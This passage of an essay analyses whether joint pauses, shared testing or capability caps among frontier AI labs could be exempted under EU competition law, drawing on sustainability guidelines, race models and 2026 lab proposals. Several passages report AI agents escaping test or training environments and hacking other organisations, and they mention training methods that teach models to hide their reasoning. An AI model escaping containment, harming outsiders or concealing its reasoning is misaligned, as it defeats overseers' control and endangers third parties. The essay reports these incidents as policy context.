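The Commission knew that many people wanted it to count benefits to society more fully. According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The New Sustainability Chapter in the Horizontal Guidelines* (2023), critics of the 2022 draft called it too cautious and some hoped for fundamental change. The final text kept the Commission's position on benefits outside the relevant market. Conventus Law reports that the Commission believes it has no authority to go further.

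In 2021, after rejecting the agreements on coal plants and the Chicken of Tomorrow, the Dutch competition authority (ACM) published a second draft of its *Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements*. The draft proposed that buyers need not always be fully compensated when an agreement reduces environmental damage. Stibbe's *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements* contrasts this draft with the Commission's guidelines, which kept the stricter rule of full compensation.

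In 2023, ACM replaced the draft with a policy rule that is more modest in form. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Sustainability and Competition* (2023) explains that ACM will stop investigating an environmental agreement if, on a first look, it seems plausible that the agreement is necessary for the environmental benefits and that those benefits sufficiently outweigh the harm to competition. Buyers must still receive an appreciable and objective part of the benefits, and enough competition must remain. The rule sets out which cases ACM will pursue but does not change what Article 101 prohibits, so the Commission could still investigate and a customer could still sue.

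If ACM's rule covered AI safety, agreement C would have a good chance at 0.25 points. Buyers would receive €13.5 billion of benefits, which is appreciable, and total benefits of €34 billion would exceed the cost. But the rule covers environmental damage, and an engineered pandemic does not obviously qualify.

Since 2021, Austrian cartel law has treated consumers as receiving a fair share if the benefits "contribute substantially to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy", in the Austrian Federal Competition Authority's translation of the *Federal Cartel Act 2005*. Austria made this change because, according to the authority's *AFCA publishes draft guidelines on the application sustainability agreements asking for comments*, the ordinary exemption may count ecological benefits only partly or not at all when they arrive late or go to the general public instead of the buyers.

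Under the Austrian rule, the Austrian Federal Competition Authority still requires companies to prove that the ecological benefits fully compensate for the harm to competition. The rule therefore changes who may receive the benefits but not how large they must be. In the worked example, this would return the break-even figure to 0.15 points.

Labs could not use the Austrian rule, though. It covers only ecological goals, and the authority generally excludes even animal welfare and labour standards. The rule also applies only to agreements that do not affect trade between member states, and an agreement among frontier labs would almost certainly do so. In *AFCA publishes final guidelines on sustainability agreements for companies*, the authority wrote that it remained to be seen for which agreements its guidance would matter.

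The UK's competition authority also counts a wider range of benefits for climate agreements because it sees climate change as a "special category of threat", according to JD Supra's *Environmental sustainability agreements*.

These exceptions show that requiring full compensation is a choice, since other authorities and legislators have relaxed the requirement. Labs could argue that preventing a catastrophe that might kill millions deserves the same treatment. But the exceptions also suggest that this would be hard to obtain, because each covers the environment or the climate, where governments had already adopted targets. The EU has no comparable target for catastrophic risk from AI.

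### Should buyers receive full compensation?

The best legal argument for the rule is the wording of Article 101(3), which requires that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit. A pause that saved many people but left every customer worse off would be hard to reconcile with that wording. Don's objection to the coal agreement, that companies should not choose a public interest and make their customers pay for it, also applies to labs, because subscribers cannot vote on who runs Anthropic or OpenAI the way they can vote on who taxes them.

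Requiring full compensation for buyers also makes the judge's task more manageable, because the judge only has to decide whether one identifiable group is better or worse off. Without that limit, companies could keep adding beneficiaries until their agreement passed, especially if they could include future generations.

In the AI example, however, the rule offers little protection against exaggerated claims. Counting only buyers instead of all residents multiplies the required reduction by 2.5, while lowering the assumed death toll from 4.5 million to 45,000 multiplies it by 100. A court worried about exaggerated claims of catastrophe would do better to examine the evidence of danger than to rely on the definition of consumers.

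The first argument against requiring full compensation is that it would block agreements that benefit residents as a whole. If a pause cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.25 points, residents would gain about €14 billion after the cost, yet the exemption would fail because too much of the gain would go to people who don't buy the product. The rule is strictest when a small group's purchases endanger everyone else. If only 1% of residents bought frontier AI and the pause still cost each of them €111, the total cost would be €500 million. The pause would be worthwhile for the EU if it cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.0037 points, but fully compensating the buyers would still require a cut of 0.37 points, a hundred times as much.

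Bellis (2023) complains that the Commission is suspicious of sustainability agreements that may raise prices. The suspicion is understandable, since most cartels aim to raise prices. But an agreement that protects people who don't buy the product will often cost buyers something, and if buyers would happily pay for that protection, companies may not need an agreement to provide it.

A further objection comes from the polluter-pays principle, one of the principles on which the Treaty bases EU environmental policy. ACM relied on similar reasoning in its 2021 draft. If demand for a product causes damage, it can be fair for its buyers to bear some of the cost of preventing that damage. For example, drivers whose exhaust harms other people have no strong claim to compensation when cleaner fuel costs more.

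The polluter-pays argument is weaker for AI. A driver's car pollutes the air, but a subscriber who asks a chatbot for a recipe does not directly endanger anyone. Subscriptions do help pay for the next, more dangerous model, but that makes subscribers more like a bank's depositors than like drivers. The labs decide what to build and release, so if anyone in the market resembles a polluter, it is the labs, and the principle would suggest that they should bear the cost of a pause themselves.

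Each lab could partly compensate buyers by lowering its own prices during the pause, which would reduce the loss that the safety benefits have to cover. If prices fell by an average of €50 per buyer over the six months, the cost of the pause to buyers would drop from €20 billion to €11 billion, and the break-even cut would fall from 0.37 to about 0.20 points. Each lab would have to set its discount alone, because an agreement on the size of the discount would be an agreement on prices.

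## Must labs act jointly, or could each act alone?

If labs have to set their discounts independently during a pause, a challenger will ask why they could not also decide independently to pause. The labs have to answer that question under the third condition of Article 101(3), indispensability.

### The two-part test

To meet this condition under the European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, both the agreement as a whole and each restriction in it must be reasonably necessary for the benefit.

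One of the Commission's hypothetical examples shows why the second part matters. A frozen pizza maker appoints a wholesaler as its only distributor in one country, which cuts distribution costs by 30%. The pizza maker promises that its distributors in other countries will neither look for customers in the wholesaler's territory nor accept orders from there. The Commission thinks the ban on looking for customers is probably indispensable, because the wholesaler would have little reason to advertise the pizzas if other distributors could take the sales. It rejects the ban on accepting orders, even though both bans are part of the same useful agreement.

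A restriction is indispensable if the benefit would be much smaller or much less likely without it. Labs don't have to prove that safety would be impossible otherwise. The Commission doesn't expect companies to consider purely theoretical alternatives. It objects only when a realistic alternative is reasonably clear, and the companies then have to explain why that alternative would work significantly less well.

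The test becomes stricter as the restriction becomes more severe, and the Commission thinks the most serious restrictions are unlikely to pass. Agreement C, the triggered pause, would therefore face a much stricter test than agreement A, on shared testing.

### Why a careful lab might lose

The Commission starts from the view that each company should decide for itself how to be sustainable. If buyers value the result, the market will reward the companies that choose well. The Commission's guidelines recognise several situations in which this does not happen. Buyers may be unable to judge a benefit that comes later. A company may also suffer a "first mover disadvantage". In the Commission's example, a firm pays to teach consumers about a sustainable product, and competitors then launch their own versions without bearing that cost. An agreement may be necessary "in an initial phase" to prevent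 this free-riding.

A lab that pauses loses customers to rivals that carry on, and its caution protects those rivals as much as it protects the lab itself. This problem is closer to the Commission's case of two washing-machine makers that drop their polluting models while eight others keep selling them.

In the table, two labs each choose whether to pause for six months. The figures are invented profits in billions of euros, minus what each lab expects to lose from an accident.

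| | Lab 2 pauses | Lab 2 carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab 1 pauses** | 3 each | Lab 1: −1; Lab 2: 5 |
| **Lab 1 carries on** | Lab 1: 5; Lab 2: −1 | 2 each |

If Lab 2 pauses, Lab 1 earns €5 billion by carrying on and €3 billion by pausing. If Lab 2 carries on, Lab 1 earns €2 billion by carrying on and loses €1 billion by pausing. Lab 1 therefore does better by carrying on whatever Lab 2 does. Lab 2 is in the same position, so both carry on and earn €2 billion each, although they would earn €3 billion each if both paused. This prisoner's dilemma is the labs' best argument for a binding agreement.

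However, the argument fails if customers would reward a lab that paused alone with more than €3 billion of extra business. Each lab would then pause without an agreement, as the Commission's starting point implies.

Or suppose carrying on alone earns only €2.5 billion, because customers distrust a lab that ignores the danger. Each lab now prefers to pause as long as it is sure the other will. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The labs need a way to check on each other, but not a promise backed by penalties.

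Anthropic's promise to pause if its rivals verifiably do the same fits this second description. A challenger could accept that promise as sincere and argue that verification is enough. The labs would then have to show that at least one important rival would carry on even if it knew the others had stopped.

### A model of the race

Felstead cites a more formal version of the argument, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the paper's model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so taking more care lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's safety level is also the probability that no disaster follows.

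A team gets 1 if it wins safely, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the teams mind losing to each other.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities. A runner-up can overtake a leader with safety level s only by choosing a level just below s minus the leader's lead, and that is also its chance of winning without a disaster. If it stays behind, it can expect s × (1 − e). It therefore stays behind only if s × e is no larger than the lead, so the most care the leader can afford is

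safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster drops to 40%.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger of an AI disaster, especially if taking risks matters more than skill in developing the AI. They also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

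A judge should treat this as an argument about incentives, not as evidence that racing has made AI less safe. The model assumes that taking care slows a team down. It also assumes a single race with one winner, in which no customer, court or regulator punishes a careless team. Real labs release new AI models every few months to largely the same customers, and a lab that falls behind can catch up.

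The result on leads also supports both answers. A team that is ahead can exercise some caution without anyone's agreement, in proportion to its lead. On this reasoning, labs need an agreement only for restraint that would set them back by more than their lead. The result on information suggests that agreement A carries a risk, because labs that learn how advanced their rivals are, without promising one another anything, might race harder. An independent body that shares information about faults but not capabilities would reduce that risk.

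### What labs have done alone

A challenger could cite Anthropic as good evidence that a lab can act alone. In April 2026 the company gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). By early September it had also made what Fortune (2026) calls temporary pace changes. On 30 November it announced that it would delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

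In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that acting alone works through a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible practice attracts recruits and customers until other companies copy it. He writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead. His account strongly supports a competition authority's view that rivalry improves safety. He also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which a challenger would quote against agreement C, although that agreement would stop only certain models.

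Others complain that labs want governments to make them do what they could do voluntarily. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) says this criticism of the July employees' statement has merit.

Anthropic has also made the opposite argument, that a lab pausing alone only changes who is in front. The essay by its institute, which Felstead quotes, warns that a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". Felstead also cites a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, which called on all labs to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

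A lab that paused alone for six months could lose its whole lead, since leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, an evaluation institute, found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, rivals' models could handle tasks nearly three times as long by the end of the pause.

The two sets of statements are easier to reconcile than they look, because Anthropic did much less alone than agreement C would require. Anthropic lost sales by restricting Mythos Preview, but it kept the model. Its training delay was about a quarter as long as the pause in agreement C.

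The waiting periods before a lab uses a new model to develop further ones are better evidence. Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for all labs, but Anthropic is trying 14 days on its own. If fear of rivals explains the gap, the gap is a rough measure of how much caution competition prevents. However, Anthropic calls the 14 days an experiment, so it might have started with a short period even without rivals.

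A judge would be right to discount public statements from companies that want permission to cooperate. Internal documents written before any dispute would be more convincing, such as a board paper showing that a lab decided against pausing alone because of what a named competitor would do. Without such evidence, I expect a judge would accept that labs cannot stop alone for six months, but not that they need an agreement to delay a release by a few weeks.

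### Less restrictive ways to the same benefit

A lab could make a safety promise on its own, but it could also drop that promise when keeping it became expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not ad hoc decisions to slow down. A lab could make its promise more predictable by publicly committing to give a year's notice before withdrawing it, but it would still lose ground to its rivals.

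Outside evaluators are a stronger alternative. Under Amodei's September plan, they would examine training processes as well as finished models, and he calls them the key to verifying any promise about pacing. Constantin reports that they would be free to publish their findings. Anthropic has since begun working with outside evaluators.

Suppose every lab admitted evaluators, the evaluators published any serious failure, and each lab decided alone how to respond. The labs would make no promises to each other, and the arrangement would restrict competition very little as long as the reports did not reveal release plans. In an assurance game, it might achieve nearly everything that agreement C would. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would fail, because a lab that read about its rival's dangerous model would see a chance to overtake. The labs would have to persuade the judge that they are in a prisoner's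 dilemma, and their case would be stronger if they had tried this arrangement first, as the washing-machine producers in the Commission's example tried advertising.

Separate contracts with a common auditor would be less restrictive than agreement C only if the auditor could stop just the lab whose model had failed. That lab would then bear all the losses from an honest test, so it would have a reason to choose a lenient auditor or not to sign.

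The closest alternative to agreement B, the common release standard, is a safety label that leaves labs free to sell models without it. A label might work for faults that hurt the customer, but it would work badly for misuse, since a buyer gains little from knowing that a model won't help other people make a pathogen. This is a good reason for a binding standard, which the Commission generally accepts if it is a minimum that companies may exceed. Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2023) calls the safe harbour's acceptance of binding minimums a "step change" for companies that fear moving first.

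Agreement D, the fixed cap, must also be compared with agreement C, which restricts competition less because its pause begins only after a failed test, while the cap is permanent. To justify the cap, the labs would have to show that a test would come too late for the danger they fear.

### What the AI Act already requires

The remaining alternative is public regulation, much of which exists in the EU. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test their models, reduce risks, maintain security and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Constantin reports that the EU left these duties unchanged when it simplified its AI rules in 2026.

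The European Commission considers that an agreement to comply with a legal requirement is not indispensable, because the legislator has decided that each company must comply individually. Where the law requires labs to test their models, for example, five labs could not justify a restriction by saying it ensured that they all did so.

Poor enforcement of the law is also a weak argument for joint action. An open letter described by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, argues that the most demanding duties rely on the labs' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including those about computing power and test results. That capacity would address the enforcement problem without giving competitors a reason to police one another.

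The Commission allows two exceptions. Companies may still need an agreement to reach a substantially higher standard than the law sets, or to reach the legal goal faster or more cheaply, if the law leaves room for it. Agreement A could use the second exception, since Article 55 requires incident reports to go to the AI Office but not to other labs that may have the same fault. Agreement B could use the first, since Article 55 obliges developers to reduce systemic risk but doesn't specify by how much, and the labs could agree on a demanding standard.

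Enforcement has only just begun. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations, including how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. On 6 December it was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

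These cases may show how far the Act reaches. The Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but legal experts doubt it. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. If it does not, labs have more room to argue for an agreement about models still in development, which are the models a pause would apply to.

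The Commission's new powers are a serious problem for agreement C. A lab whose model fails a test could report it to the AI Office, which might restrict the model. The Court of Justice told the Slovak banks that had shut out an unlicensed competitor to complain to the authorities, and it would probably tell labs the same. But restricting one finished model would not stop four other labs from developing similar ones. The part of agreement C that would stop them goes beyond anything the AI Act clearly requires, so it is the part the labs might show to be indispensable, though it also restricts competition most.

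The possibility of future legislation is a weaker objection, since labs can ask for a law but cannot enact one. National legislation might also not be enough. Lifland thinks the long slowdown he favours would probably require an international deal, because the US lead over China is too short. If governments did adopt binding limits, an agreement among labs to observe the same limits would no longer be indispensable, so any exemption for it would end.

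### Agreement C, clause by clause

A court that accepted the need for some joint pause would then examine each clause. According to the essay by Anthropic's institute, a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Competition law requires much the same precision, because labs cannot show that a vague restriction is necessary.

#### The trigger

A vague trigger such as "unacceptable risk" would let the labs stop competing whenever it suited them. The clause should name the capability, the test and the score that counts as failure, and leave the decision to an independent tester.

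The agreement should also require a second test before the labs pause. Suppose nine of ten failures are false alarms and a repeat test exposes six of the nine. The labs would then pause four times instead of ten. If each pause costs buyers €20 billion, they would lose €80 billion instead of €200 billion. The repeat test takes a little time, but skipping it is hard to justify.

The rule that all labs must stop is the most vulnerable part. A lab may have to check its own similar model for the fault, but it could do so within weeks. Once the model has passed, the only reason to hold it back is to keep the lab that failed from losing ground because it tested honestly. A challenger could answer that an independent tester makes cheating difficult, or that a common fund could compensate the lab that failed. The fund is a poor substitute, since money does not restore a lost lead and it would pay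 labs for building dangerous models. The independent tester is a better answer. I think the duty to stop and check would survive, but a six-month stop for a lab whose model has passed probably would not.

#### Notice

An agreement could not require labs to tell competitors everything, but it should be able to require them to send the full report to an independent body, as suggested for agreement A, if that body tells the other labs only what the danger is and how to look for it.

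#### Verification

The verification clause is the easiest to defend. It restricts competition very little if outsiders do the checking, and Anthropic made verification a condition of pausing. The evaluators could report only whether each lab has stopped the work covered by the agreement. Reporting how each lab uses its computing power during the pause would give rivals far more information than they need.

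#### Penalties

If the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to pause won't hold unless there is a penalty for breaking it. In the table, a lab that secretly carries on while the other pauses earns €2 billion more than if it had paused too. If nobody found out until the six months were over, the penalty would have to exceed that amount.

With good verification, a much smaller penalty is enough. Suppose profits arrive evenly over the six months, evaluators discover a breach within a month, and the other lab may then resume at once. The most a lab can gain by cheating is about €333 million, and only if it cheats in the last month. If evaluators need just a week, the most it can gain is about €77 million. Labs would struggle to show that they need a penalty far above the possible gain. They should also pay the penalty to someone other than their competitors, so that no lab profits from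 accusing another.

A promise to cut off an offender's computing power or refuse to deal with it would almost certainly fail the indispensability condition, because a fine and the right to resume would deter cheating with much less harm to competition.

#### The end date

The Commission accepts that a restriction may be indispensable for only a limited time. Each lab should therefore be free to resume once its own model passes, and no lab whose model has not failed should have to pause for more than six months. An open-ended pause "until the risk is acceptable" would keep buyers waiting even if the repair had stalled.

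Setting a fixed date would not necessarily lead to the dangerous model being put on the market. The AI Act would still require its developer to reduce the risk, and the developer could choose on its own to withhold the model until it was fixed.

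## Would a pause or a compute cap eliminate competition?

A fixed end date also makes a pause more likely to meet the fourth condition of Article 101(3). That condition denies an exemption to any agreement that gives its parties "the possibility of eliminating competition" for a substantial part of the products concerned. The possibility is enough, so labs could fail the condition even if they had never used their agreement to raise a price or hold back a harmless model.

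### How much competition has to remain?

The law sets no percentage for a "substantial part". An authority first defines the relevant market, and the outcome may depend on that definition. If frontier models form a market of their own, the five labs in the running example have 90% of it. If many buyers would switch to cheaper or slightly older models, the market is wider and the labs' share is smaller.

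Under the 2004 Guidelines, a competition authority compares competition before the agreement with competition after it. Where competition was already weak, a small further loss can eliminate it. The authority considers both existing competitors and those that could realistically enter the market. It cannot rely on market shares alone, because a rival that is unable to expand, or has no incentive to, exerts little competitive pressure.

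In one of the Commission's hypothetical examples, shipping lines with more than 70% of a market coordinate their timetables and prices, and prices rise by 30% to 100%. Four other lines remain, the largest with about 14% of the market, but they add no significant capacity, nobody new enters, and the coordinating lines keep their customers. The Commission concludes that the agreement lets the coordinating lines eliminate competition despite these rivals. In a dispute over a pause, the corresponding evidence would be whether customers left the paused labs for competitors.

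Eliminating competition is a narrower concept than dominance. An agreement may meet the fourth condition even if it gives the parties a dominant position, according to two judgments on transatlantic shipping cited in the Commission's 2004 Guidelines (Official Journal of the European Union, 2004). But an exemption doesn't protect the parties from Article 102, which separately bans abuse of a dominant position. Labs that used an exempted pause to drive out a start-up could still breach that ban.

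The European Commission insists that some competition remain "regardless of the extent of the benefits". A pause that was certain to save 4.5 million lives would therefore not qualify for an exemption if it eliminated competition. The Commission usually argues that rivalry brings more efficiency and innovation in the longer run. That is a good argument for products such as tyres but a poor one for catastrophes, because people who die in a disaster cannot benefit from later competition. A better justification is that companies can ask for legislation if they think competition has to stop altogether.

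### Two rules that help the labs

The sustainability chapter of the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines makes the fourth condition easier to meet than it sounds. An agreement that covers an entire industry can meet it if the parties still "compete vigorously on at least one important parameter of competition". For example, the European Commission says an agreement can end competition on quality or variety if price is also important in that industry and the parties remain free to compete on it.

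The other rule allows companies to eliminate competition for a limited time if this doesn't affect how competition develops afterwards. For example, competitors may temporarily limit production of a product variant that contains a non-sustainable ingredient while they introduce a sustainable substitute.

Labs could make a similar argument even if AI safety does not count as sustainability. In *Super League*, the Court of Justice treated a large market share as only one sign that competition might disappear. It also asked whether an agreement that ends one form of competition leaves others in place.

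Agreement C, the triggered pause, would leave considerable room for competition. The labs could still undercut one another's prices, make their existing models faster or more reliable, and build new products on those models, such as tools for programmers or lawyers. A pause might lower prices, because chips that no longer train the next model can serve customers instead. But a lab that knows no rival will release a better model for six months has less reason to offer discounts. Price changes during a first pause would be important evidence.

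Labs could also compete on safety, as long as each is free to test more strictly than the others and advertise the results. The carmakers in the recycling cartel had agreed not to advertise in this way.

Under Agreement D, the fixed cap, the labs could rely on the first rule because much the same list remains, but not on the second because the cap has no end.

#### How temporary is a triggered pause?

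Agreement C can trigger more than one six-month pause a year. Suppose each of the five labs tests three new models a year, and one test in ten ends in a confirmed failure. That makes 1.5 pauses a year on average, or nine months out of twelve if none overlap. If one test in five fails, there would be three pauses a year, adding up to eighteen months, and the labs would hardly ever be free to compete. An authority would want to know how often the trigger is likely to operate, as well as how long each pause lasts.

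The pause must also leave later competition unaffected, which is a problem for the labs because the agreement is meant to affect it. Without the agreement, a lab that stopped to repair its model would fall behind, and another might take the lead for years, whereas under the agreement they restart in roughly the order in which they stopped. The labs could argue that earlier competition produced that order and that anyone may change it after the pause, but a court would compare the result with what would have happened without the agreement.

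Agreement C is meant to remove the competitive disadvantage a lab faces when it pauses alone. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and said it did so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Letting each lab resume once its own model passes would remove less of that disadvantage, but it would make the second rule much easier to satisfy.

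### Is the race to build better models too important to stop?

The one-parameter rule is hard to reconcile with the Commission's older guidance. Under the 2004 Guidelines, an agreement fails if it eliminates competition in one of its most important forms, particularly competition on price or in "innovation and development of new products". An agreement that stopped labs from developing better models would therefore fail even if the labs remained free to set their own prices.

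The two texts can be reconciled only in part. In the 2023 example, which concerns quality and variety, washing-machine makers that drop their worst models give up some variety but can still invent better machines, whereas labs under a cap agree not to build better AI systems. A court that read the texts together would probably require that the labs set prices freely and still compete in some real way to innovate. *Metro* supports the first requirement, since the Court of Justice said there that price competition may never be eliminated, though it is not the only effective kind.

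Competition in innovation is rivalry over products that don't exist yet. It matters to buyers before anything goes on sale, because a company that fears a rival's next product works harder on its own products. In 2017 the Commission allowed the chemical companies Dow and DuPont to merge only after DuPont agreed to sell most of its pesticide research organisation. Few companies in the world could still discover new pesticides, and the Commission expected the merged company to cut research. That was a merger case, but the concern would be the same if five labs agreed to stop working on their next models.

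#### Counting the research efforts that remain

The Commission tries to preserve this kind of competition through the conditions in its block exemption for joint research. According to the preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023), the market-share limits and excluded restrictions generally prevent the parties from eliminating competition. No share limit applies to companies that don't compete in the products their research would improve or replace, for example because the research would create an entirely new demand. The Commission expects agreements between such companies to eliminate competition in innovation only in exceptional circumstances, and it can then withdraw the exemption.

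Frontier labs could hardly rely on this, because each new generation of models replaces the one before it. Their 90% market share is also far above the 25% limit for competitors, so they would have to show that their agreement itself meets the conditions of Article 101(3).

The Commission's 2022 draft of the regulation would have required at least three comparable research efforts to remain outside certain agreements, but the Commission dropped that requirement from the final text. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new block exemption regulation and horizontal guidelines on research development agreements*, the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines keep a looser version, treating innovation agreements as generally harmless if enough third parties have competing projects.

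Some projects are too small or too late to count as competition. In its 2011 guidelines, the Commission looked at a rival's money, staff, know-how and timing, and at whether it could bring the results to market. By that standard, a company with its own data centres and a model a few months behind is probably a rival to a frontier lab, while a university group with a clever training method is not.

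### Can outsiders keep competition alive?

Revenue understates the competition the five labs face. Everyone else earns only 10% of revenue, which makes competition look weaker than in the shipping example. But the strongest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and earn those developers little for the amount of use they get. They trail the leading American models by some months, but many customers don't need the best model for routine work. The developer's own capacity also matters less than usual, because any cloud company with enough chips can run the model and sell access to it.

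Those developers put less pressure on the labs at the frontier. US export controls limit the chips they can buy, and some European companies and public bodies won't use Chinese models for sensitive work. Mistral is more likely to win those customers, and its opposition to the slowdown suggests that it would not voluntarily stop with the others.

Newcomers can also become serious competitors quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and within about two years its models competed with those of much older labs. This shows that entry is possible, but Musk had access to billions of dollars, so it doesn't show that entry is easy.

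A long pause would strengthen labs outside the agreement. An outside lab that started four months behind and kept its pace would be two months ahead after a six-month pause. Competition at the frontier would then survive, but the labs inside the agreement would no longer be in the lead.

#### The effect on the safety case

Strong outsiders make the fourth condition easier for labs to meet but the first two harder, a "catch-22" that Hua and Belfield noticed in 2021. In the running example, agreement C has to cut the probability of catastrophe by about 0.37 percentage points to compensate buyers. If there is a 50% chance that an outsider releases an equally dangerous model during the pause and makes it useless, the pause would have to cut the probability by 0.74 points in the other half of cases. The requirement would fall somewhat if customers could switch to the outsider's model, because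 the pause would then cost them less than €20 billion.

An open-weight release would be particularly bad for safety because the developer could not withdraw the model after someone found a dangerous fault. Copies would already be on other people's computers.

The labs' case is strongest between these extremes, where outsiders are good enough to take ordinary business from them but too far behind to build the model that the pause delays. A developer nine months behind might meet both conditions during a six-month pause. It would keep prices down for customers who want help with emails or code, but would still be three months behind the paused labs when they resumed. The gap would not last under agreement D, because any outsider that keeps improving eventually passes a fixed cap.

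An authority might answer that a lab outside the agreement that is nine months behind preserves competition on price but not on innovation. If the authority applied the 2004 Guidelines strictly, the participating labs would also have to show that they were still innovating in areas the pause didn't cover.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 is the clearest public version of agreement D so far. Constantin reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set it, who would check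 compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

A challenger could quote the same essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman write that "competition drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power".

They suggest perplexity as a yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers often express the same thing as "loss", and lower is better for both. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published the company's own results.

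*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal that labs could use individually. Each lab would adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. If each lab really decides alone, Article 101 doesn't apply. But the limits are unlikely to become common unless the labs respond to one another, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Altman as hoping that the field can agree on them.

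Publishing the scores also carries a smaller risk. Pachocki admits that the scores give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and thezvi notes that they include an internal model that comes after GPT-6.2. Under agreement A, labs would be wise to keep that kind of information from one another. Publishing it to everyone is less suspicious than exchanging it privately, but four rivals still learn how good OpenAI's next model may be.

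### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to write code, solve science problems and act as an assistant.

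OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but very different capability scores, 127 and 149, according to Anthropic's figures reported in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). A Chinese technology column, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), gives more of these figures. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, clearly better than o3's roughly 0.90, but scored only 137. If labs had agreed not to go below 0.89, they would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

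Lorica also cites Anthropic's objections that labs under a loss limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

#### How the yardstick changes the legal risk

These weaknesses would help the labs under the fourth condition. If a loss limit leaves so much room for improvement, it doesn't eliminate competition in innovation. For example, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training. Labs competed hard throughout that time, and a limit near GPT-4's loss would have left most of that competition in place.

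The same evidence undermines the labs' case under the first condition, because a limit that would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years would also have prevented little danger.

A cap on a broad capability score would be harder to get round, which would strengthen the safety case. But once every lab had reached the cap, none could offer customers a more capable model, so of all the yardsticks, this one comes closest to eliminating competition in innovation.

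A loss limit restricts labs more than a cap on computing power does, since it also stops a lab that reaches the same loss with half the chips. That is worse for competition but may be better for safety. thezvi quotes an employee of METR, the evaluation institute, who thinks perplexity is a much better guide than computing power alone because so much progress now comes from efficiency.

Labs could avoid much of this conflict with a narrower measure. Few customers want a model that can design a pathogen, so a limit on that ability would hardly affect what labs sell, provided they can remove the ability without weakening the model's others. Labs could also agree to avoid a particular training method, such as one that teaches models to hide their reasoning. In a closely analogous case, the European Commission accepts that competitors may give up a polluting technology if they still compete on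 the price or quality of the final product.

Kaplan's main concern is AI that improves itself without human oversight, which suggests limiting how labs use their models internally. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) also describes Amodei's proposal for such a limit, under which a lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. If the lab could sell the new model during the wait, customers would lose nothing immediately. Later models would still arrive more slowly, so a joint promise to wait would restrict innovation, but it would be far from ending it.

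### Four designs compared

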